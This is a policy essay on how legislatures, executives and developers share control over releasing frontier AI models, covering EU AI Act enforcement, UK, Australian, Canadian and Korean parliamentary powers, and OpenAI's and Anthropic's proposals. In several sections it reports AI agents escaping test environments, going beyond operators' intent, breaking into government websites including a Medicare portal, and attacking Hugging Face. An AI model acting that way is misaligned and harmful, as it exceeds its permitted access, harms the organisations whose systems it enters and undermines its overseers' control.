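The AI Act's Chapter V covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Publishing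 the weights under an open licence doesn't exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

Article 88 makes the Commission the only enforcer of these duties. It works through its AI Office and takes advice from an AI Board of national representatives. Governments therefore keep an advisory role after the law has passed, but Parliament has no vote on the Board.

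### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission's powers run from questions to penalties:

1. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk. The developer has to give access.
3. Under Article 93 it can request that the developer correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
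4. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice. None of these steps requires a vote in Parliament.

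Before August, the Commission could see an unreleased model only if the developer agreed, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered access to a new model, but talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos were harder. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments but would not discuss which model versions it might examine.

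### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

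Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Office was still analysing the replies to its August questions. Virkkunen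 said enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations could follow.

A slow start is understandable. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the unit that supervises the most advanced models had 37 officials when its powers began, and no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. But more staff would not solve everything. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena wants a public taxonomy to make these choices visible.

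### Four ways to change the rules

Parliament's influence after enactment depends on which procedure the Commission uses.

| Route | Example | Who writes the change | What Parliament can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (Article 97) | The compute threshold in Article 51 | Commission | Veto it with 361 votes |
| Implementing act (Article 98) | How the Commission carries out evaluations under Article 92 | Commission, with a committee of national officials | Object, without binding effect |
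| Code of practice (Article 56) | How developers assess systemic risk | Independent experts, after consultation | Comment |
| New law | The 2026 Omnibus | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council amend | Amend or reject it |

A delegated act lets the Commission change less essential parts of a law without a new law. Suppose it wants to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The steps come from the European Commission's *Article 97*, and the majorities from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union:

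1. The Commission consults experts from each member state.
2. It adopts the act on, say, 1 February 2027 and notifies Parliament and the Council that day.
3. Each has until 1 May to object. Either can extend the period by three months, to 1 August.
4. Parliament can object by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of population as well as the number of governments. An objection from either one stops the act.
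5. If neither objects in time, the new threshold takes effect. It can do so earlier if both say they won't object.

Members who abstain or stay away in effect help the Commission, because an objection needs the same number of votes however many members vote. In July 2022, an objection to classifying some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments got 278 votes but needed 353. But in September 2016, members vetoed technical rules on investment products by 602 votes to 4.

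Parliament can only accept or reject a delegated act as a whole. If it misses the deadline to object, it can still revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold, but under Article 97 a revocation doesn't affect acts already in force. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, it would stay there until the Commission or a new law changed it back.

Parliament's veto gives it a power that neither chamber of Congress has had since *Chadha*. But the veto can only block changes, so members could not lower the 10^25 threshold themselves if they thought it had become too high. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk under Article 52, and Parliament has no right to object.

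The delegation lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. MEPs would have to act by about 1 May 2029, just before the European elections due that June, when they will have little time for a procedural dispute.

### Implementing acts and the code

Implementing acts set the details for applying a law uniformly. A committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft, and a qualified majority of governments can block it. If Parliament says that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review it but may keep it unchanged.

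Under Article 92, the Commission uses implementing acts to set the conditions for evaluations and the procedure for choosing independent experts. These rules affect how thoroughly outsiders can examine a model, and national governments have a binding say over them that Parliament lacks.

Parliament has even less say over the code of practice. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts filled in the details after consulting developers, civil society groups and others, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

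Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act had the opposite complaint about a draft of the code. In March 2025 they wrote to Virkkunen, objecting that the draft would narrow what lawmakers had agreed by making it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are not on that list, though signatories must consider them when they look for further systemic risks.

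The negotiators had a point, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and Parliament never voted on the shorter list. But legislators could hardly have written test procedures for models that didn't exist yet, and the code does not replace the Act. Meta still has to meet Article 55 by other means, and the Commission can question a signatory about a risk that the code covers only lightly.

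The code now has even less formal status. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and make it generally valid across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this option because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, after considering the AI Board's opinion. Parliament agreed to this change but gave up little, because it had no veto under the old procedure either.

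### What Parliament decided in 2026

The Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the AI Act through the ordinary legislative procedure, which requires both Parliament and the Council to accept a text before it becomes law. Its main purpose was to delay duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

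Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Members who disliked the delay had limited room to bargain, because rejecting the law would have meant that the first duties applied in August without the technical standards meant to explain them.

Parliament and the Council delayed the duties but did not let the Commission decide when they would start. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the duties start after it decided that standards and other support were ready, or on set final dates if it had not decided by then. The adopted law has fixed dates that don't depend on standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

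Parliament and the Council also added a ban that was not in the original proposal. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Parliament and the Council thus wrote a condition for release into the law itself, rather than leaving the Commission to decide whether there should be one. They could do the same for other systems, such as models that can carry out cyberattacks without help.

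But they can legislate only on a proposal from the Commission. Parliament can ask for one, and the Commission can decline if it gives reasons. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new approach. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act.

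### Members who ask for enforcement

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees have a joint working group that monitors how the Commission applies the Act. Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, lead it. The group can question officials, but it can't order a developer to hand over documents or stop a release.

Parliament also can't force a developer to appear, whereas a US congressional committee can issue a subpoena. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined to meet members and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the dangers of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

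Members have therefore pressed the Commission in public. Axel Voss, a German conservative from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party who also worked on the Act, said its enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to a summary of Politico's report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter asking EU leaders to make sure the Commission uses all its powers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

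Parliament has called for closer scrutiny of AI in a resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It proposed an "AI observatory" to help its committees evaluate AI laws, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The proposal is "budget-neutral", so the new unit would have to take its staff from elsewhere.

The EU's annual budget, which Parliament decides with the Council, may be its most practical way to influence enforcement. The Omnibus added a requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so members still have to win the funding each year. Their stronger powers are harder to use. A quarter of members can request a committee of inquiry into how the Commission applies EU law. Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, by two-thirds of the votes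 cast and a majority of all members, but it is unlikely to do so over a delayed investigation of one AI company.

### The day of a launch

No EU body has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the compute threshold, so officials may know about it months in advance. Signatories to the code provide a safety report by the time they put the model on the market, though in some circumstances they can send the full version up to 15 working days later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, but the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the result.

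Unreleased models are a harder case. The New York Times, summarised in Uuk's October newsletter, reported that it was unclear whether the Act covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Virkkunen maintains that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Both can be right about different models. Once a company puts a model on the EU market, the Commission can ask how the company assessed the model's risks during development. If the company never releases the model in the EU, the Commission's authority is much less certain.

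The Act does require approval before release for some biometric systems, which will need an outside assessment once the delayed high-risk duties take effect. The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment when the system's developer also built the underlying model. A company could therefore need approval to sell a face-recognition product but not to release the far more capable model behind it.

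A general approval requirement could let a unit of about 40 people delay every launch in Europe, and some developers might release their models elsewhere first. But the Commission's power to withdraw a model is least useful after a developer has published the weights. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Officials could then see a model before its launch, but they would need a new law to make the developer wait for their approval.

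## What can a parliament do when the government leads its majority?

A parliament whose majority is led by the government can question ministers, publish evidence and delay bills, but it can seldom pass a law on frontier AI that the government doesn't want. In Britain, two parliamentary committees called for a law on frontier AI in autumn 2026, but as of 4 December the government had not committed to one. An Australian committee got a public apology from OpenAI in October, although the company's chief executive declined to attend. Canada's AI bill and South Korea's AI law left some of their most important terms for the executive to fill in later.

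### How ministers control the agenda

In Britain, the majority that keeps a prime minister in office also lets ministers decide what the House of Commons, the elected chamber, debates on most days. Ministers can usually stop a bill they dislike early on by giving it no time for debate, whereas an American president has to veto a bill publicly after both chambers have passed it.

Backbenchers, the members who hold no government post, can introduce their own bills, but the Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a year for them. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest in a series of backbench AI bills. A text with that title from the campaign group ControlAI would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in the UK. Without ministers' support, a bill like this has almost no chance of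 becoming law.

The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, can amend bills and delay most of them for about a year. In 2025 it voted several times to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they train on. The Commons kept rejecting the requirement, and the Lords eventually gave way. The resulting Act requires ministers to publish reports on the subject but puts no such duty on developers.

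Australia's Senate is stronger because voters elect it, it can block any bill, and the government has no majority there. Senators can therefore demand changes to a bill that ministers want, but they can't enact one that ministers oppose, since the government controls the lower house.

### An institute without a statute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. No act of Parliament created it or defines its powers, and developers give it access by agreement. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a developer can therefore release a new model before the institute has seen it, or keep quiet about an incident. It also doesn't have to act on the institute's safety concerns if its own assessment differs, and can launch the model anyway.

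British regulators have more power after a product goes on sale than before. The Competition and Markets Authority said Meta made its terms fairer to consumers when it launched its Muse agent in the UK, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. But Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release that poses an unacceptable risk.

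In July 2024 the Labour government said it would seek to change this by legislating for developers of the most powerful models. According to Tech Monitor, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said later that year that a bill in that parliamentary session would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The session ended without the bill.

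Without a statute, ministers can also change the institute as they please. In February 2025 Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and focused it on serious risks with security implications. He didn't need a vote in Parliament, and a later minister wouldn't need one to close the institute. If Parliament had written the institute's duties into law, a minister who wanted to drop one would have to ask Parliament to amend the law.

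The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The worry is reasonable because engineers may be more guarded with people who can punish their employer. But a statute could give the AI Security Institute a right of access and leave a separate regulator to issue any orders. The think tank supports a narrow bill on frontier AI.

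### What questions produced

Ministers have to answer questions in Parliament, but they decide how much to say. On 20 May 2026 an MP asked what concrete steps the government would take to move beyond non-binding agreements. According to Westminster Brief, the minister began by citing existing rules on how people use AI and new powers to apply illegal-content rules to chatbots. Neither gives anyone a say over the release of a frontier model.

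In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The institute had by then documented agents crossing boundaries during cybersecurity tests. On 7 September, Narayan told the Commons about several cases in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and the institute had reported one or more of its own. Narayan announced no bill on frontier AI.

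Liam Byrne, the Labour chairman of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". To explain the approach, he referred Byrne to an article he had written for The Times and enclosed a copy. The committee got its answer on time but learned little beyond what had already appeared in the press.

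On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other Commons committees, that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, so their participation remains voluntary. The new committee may help ministers coordinate, but Cabinet committees meet in private and Parliament won't see their papers.

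### Two committees ask for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from each chamber, and Labour members hold half of its seats. It held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and not best placed to prevent harm.

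The committee called for an AI bill with tougher duties for riskier systems. High-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). An oversight body created by statute could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). The committee also wanted to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. The prohibitions it proposed would follow a public consultation and include a ban on developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence.

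The data protection regulator was less worried, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq reports. That may be right about privacy, but data protection law does little to address the risk of a model that can hack into a power station.

The government had two months to respond and missed the deadline of 14 November. When it replied, it did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statute for the institute. It said it would keep the current framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

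Byrne's committee published more detailed proposals for frontier models on 18 November. Labour MPs hold seven of its 11 seats, and it was asking a Labour government to legislate. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would use technical evidence from the institute to decide which risks society should accept.

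Most of the new power would therefore go to the executive. Parliament would vote on the bill and could question ministers about the limits they set, but the regulator would handle each release. Parliament would gain because a minister or regulator would have a legal duty to act, so MPs could ask why they hadn't. At present a minister can answer that the decision was the company's.

The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British regulator could stop a launch in Britain but not a training run in California. Parliament also couldn't have prevented the US Commerce Department from cutting off British users of Fable 5 in June.

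### Which agreements can Parliament read?

Parliament can read what the government and the companies choose to publish. The government has published general memoranda of understanding with several developers, and the AI Security Institute announces a research memorandum with Google DeepMind on its website. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were working with the institute to test and strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). Such announcements confirm that testing takes place but don't necessarily reveal when testers get a particular model, what they may publish or what happens if they object to a launch.

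No statute requires ministers to show Parliament those terms. The government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but an agreement with a company isn't a treaty.

A committee can ask for the documents, but it needs a vote of the whole House to force a minister to produce them. The Commons can demand papers through a motion called a humble address, which governments treat as binding. The motion needs a majority, so it was most useful between 2017 and 2019, when the government didn't have one. It can also work if enough government backbenchers rebel. In February 2026 Labour MPs' anger led ministers to accept a demand for papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, with the most sensitive going to the Intelligence and Security Committee. MPs could use the same arrangement for agreements with AI developers, which may contain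 trade secrets and details of security tests.

### Twelve weeks to an email

Australian legislators had a more specific grievance. An unreleased OpenAI model had got into a government website during an evaluation:

- On 18 June 2026 the model accessed non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system.
- In August OpenAI found out, while it was reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face.
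- On 10 September it notified the government in an email to a publicly listed address.
- In late September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.
- On 6 October OpenAI appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said the model did not access any personal health records, but the government did not hear about the breach until 12 weeks after it happened.

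The joint select committee on AI has 12 members from both chambers, including some from the government, some from the opposition and some independents. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

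By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Kwon said the company was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. It would now notify those affected before it fully understood an incident, and it had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

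Kwon's promises aren't binding, but he also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard about the breach by 3 September at the latest. It still wouldn't have known between June and August, because OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. Mandatory reporting would need to come with a duty to monitor agents during training and testing.

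Sam Altman declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary committee, and the committee could do little about it. Such committees can normally summon witnesses and documents. Either chamber can punish a refusal by imprisoning a person for up to six months or fining a company up to A$25,000, which is too little to matter much to OpenAI. In practice, these powers apply to people and documents in Australia but not to an executive in San Francisco.

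Other parliaments have had the same difficulty. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook declined several British invitations in 2018 and ignored a summons from a Canadian committee in 2019. But when an American businessman who held internal Facebook documents visited London in 2018, the Commons sent an official to his hotel and obtained them. A committee is more likely to get a foreign developer's records if the developer keeps staff or files in the country.

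Kwon probably came because OpenAI wanted to repair relations with the Australian government. Ministers can use this to get cooperation, but they also want American AI companies to invest in Australia, so they have a reason not to press too hard.

### Laws with the key terms left out

A government that does propose an AI law can ask parliament to leave the details to ministers. The Tony Blair Institute recommends leaving thresholds, model access and reporting formats mostly to expert authorities, because the technology changes too fast for Parliament to keep amending the law. Delegation raises similar questions in US law, but in a parliamentary system the ministers who receive the power also lead the majority that grants it. British MPs can reject regulations that ministers make under an Act but generally cannot amend them, and the Commons last rejected a set of regulations in 1979.

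Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. Most of the Act's duties applied to "high-impact systems", but the cabinet would set the criteria for those systems later. Members of parliament were therefore voting on duties without knowing which systems they would cover. The Act would have let the innovation minister order a company to stop offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The new AI and Data Commissioner would have been an official in that minister's department, which also promoted the AI industry.

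Critics attacked both features. In late 2023 legislators obtained a clearer proposal from the minister, whose amendments listed seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. The governing Liberals had no majority, so they needed opposition votes in the committee examining the bill. The committee had still not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and killed the bill.

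South Korea has a separately elected president, so its government doesn't depend on a majority in the National Assembly, but its AI Basic Act raises the same problem of delegation. The Act was passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above a certain amount of training compute must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

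The government can change the figure with a new decree. An Assembly committee can review a decree and object that it goes beyond the Act, but to overrule the decree, the Assembly would have to amend the Act. The European Parliament, by contrast, could veto a change to the EU's threshold. Fines under the Korean Act are at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

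When the Assembly passed the Act, the opposition held the majority and had just impeached the president, so loyalty to the government can't explain why the Assembly gave this decision away. More likely, legislators didn't know which number to choose, or expected any number to become outdated. They could have dealt with that by writing a first number into the Act and requiring the Assembly's approval to raise it.

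## Who should have the last word on release?

The legislature has the best claim to decide which risks are acceptable, but it can't judge each model. Developers know the most about their own models, and the executive can stop one within hours. A sensible arrangement would let the developer decide in ordinary cases, let the executive stop a release for a short time, and have the legislature set the rules for both. In proposals published in June 2026, OpenAI would keep the release decision with the company, while Anthropic would let the government block a model.

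### The case for the developer

The engineers who trained a model have usually tested it for weeks before any official sees it. They know which safeguards are weak, and they can switch off a hosted model at once. A regulator has to learn most of this from them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for binding regulation but says that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its list much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

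President Trump comes closest to this position. He has encouraged industry "self-policing", according to the Associated Press. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, says developers are responsible for what their products do, MeriTalk reported. Liability supports self-policing because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, even if no official understands the model. How far existing law makes developers pay is unsettled, and state attorneys general are now testing old consumer deception laws against OpenAI.

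Liability is least effective for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns and a court can't undo a catastrophe. Competition weakens the argument too. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra support the case for giving developers the last word, since both companies gave up a general launch without being ordered to. The attack on Hugging Face counts against it, because OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, but sometimes much less than they would need to know for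 this argument to hold. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

Better knowledge also doesn't settle whose interests should count. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the company behaved responsibly but objects that a private firm chose who could defend themselves, by its own criteria and without democratic accountability.

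### The case for the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, made the best-known modern argument for executive power in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). In a crisis, they say, legislators and judges learn the facts late and act slowly, so they grant the president broad powers and defer to him afterwards. Posner and Vermeule think this is unavoidable and mostly tolerable, because a president still needs public support and credibility. Applied to AI, their argument would leave the decision on releasing a dangerous model to a single elected official who has access to secret intelligence and whom voters can hold responsible.

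Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI also wants government to have authority over AI, whatever its present abilities. He told Axios that "you have to separate the referee from the team players". That is a good reason to take the decision away from companies, but not a reason to give it to one branch of government over another.

The Fable 5 shutdown showed how fast the executive can act. Axios reported that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down. Identifying one accountable person is much harder. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Lutnick's export-control chief said another part of the department had done the evaluation. A voter who thought the order was a mistake could blame only Trump, and he can't run for a third term.

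Posner and Vermeule could still find support in how the episode ended, since the administration lifted the order after public protest and before any court had ruled. But people could protest because two products had visibly disappeared. The public could see much less when officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. And if a president quietly allows the release of a dangerous model, voters may not know there is anything to object to until it causes harm.

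The two professors expect that a president who wants to be trusted will counter secrecy by limiting his own discretion, for example by disclosing more than the law requires or bringing in independent experts. The White House has so far done the opposite by keeping its review framework confidential.

### The case for the legislature

John Locke wrote in 1689 that lawmakers should have the same rule for "the favourite at court" and the countryman at the plough. A rule written before anyone knows which company it will affect is harder to use as a favour or a punishment.

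The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a further reason in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People disagree in good faith about justice but still need common rules, and an elected assembly where opposing sides argue and vote gives each citizen's view equal weight. Much of the dispute over frontier models is this kind of disagreement. Engineers can try to estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen, but their expertise doesn't settle how much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but companies don't have to take that into account when they plan a launch.

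In a later essay on the separation of powers, Waldron argues that government should act on a person in stages, first passing a general law and then applying it to the person's case, with a chance to contest it. Lutnick's letter announced a requirement and applied it to one company on the same day, without a hearing.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said after the Nvidia hearing that Congress "has an obligation to pass laws" because the industry's leaders can't be trusted to police themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* makes the same demand in response to the president's conduct. It urges Congress to accept the White House's March invitation to pass an AI law, but to write real rules for frontier AI, because the president's own proposal would do little except override the states.

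Actual legislatures often fall short of Waldron's ideal. The House passed its moratorium on state AI laws with little thought, and Lutnick used an export statute that Congress had shielded from most judicial review. Even a general law can leave officials plenty of room for favouritism.

Speed is the most serious difficulty. William Scheuerman, a political theorist, explains in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) why rapid change favours executives. In traditional theory, legislators write lasting rules for the future while the executive deals with the present. When technology and the economy change quickly, statutes go out of date before anyone amends them, and legislators hand discretion to officials who can keep up. Amodei similarly observes that Congress can take several years to act, while AI improves enormously in that time.

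But legislators can set rules for who may stop a model, on what grounds and for how long without keeping pace with model releases, because those rules can last through many generations of models. Legislators could also slow the technology down. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. A pause would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and it would bind only developers within reach of American law. It is a legislature's job to weigh these drawbacks against the risks.

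### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. In it, the company says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Under the blueprint, Congress would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, permanent and fund it properly. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

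CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments", and a launch could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. Certified private assessors would also check developers periodically, including their internal use of models and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

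A legislature that followed this plan would decide what a company has to find out and disclose. It would also require "appropriate" safeguards and set penalties for companies that break the rules. But the company would still judge whether the remaining danger was low enough to release the model, so the mechanism OpenAI proposes is weaker than its opening principle.

The order in which Congress adopted the parts would also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that overriding state law is quick, while the tests and assessors meant to replace it will take years to develop. In the meantime, the country could have no working rules.

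Anthropic published its proposal on 10 June, the day after it launched Fable 5 and two days before Lutnick's letter. Amodei wrote in the accompanying essay that government should be able to block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also asks for protection against political favouritism.

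Anthropic (2026) is less definite about how the power should work and offers lawmakers a set of options. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, too close to the company, or short of time or access, or if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Its remedies could include fines, a ban on deploying further models, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could:

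- forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk;
- make it go to court for any remedy, with emergency measures ending after a set period unless a judge upholds them;
- require it to hold models of equal capability to the same standard.

Officials would have struggled to meet the equal-treatment rule in June, since Anthropic says weaker models from other companies could find the same software flaws. The ban on using the agency's own assessment goes too far. If intelligence officers learned that a foreign military had found a way round a model's safeguards, the agency would have to wait until the developer, or an evaluator engaged by the developer, agreed that the danger was significant. Secret intelligence is one of the few things the executive knows better than the company does, and this option would prevent the executive from acting on it directly.

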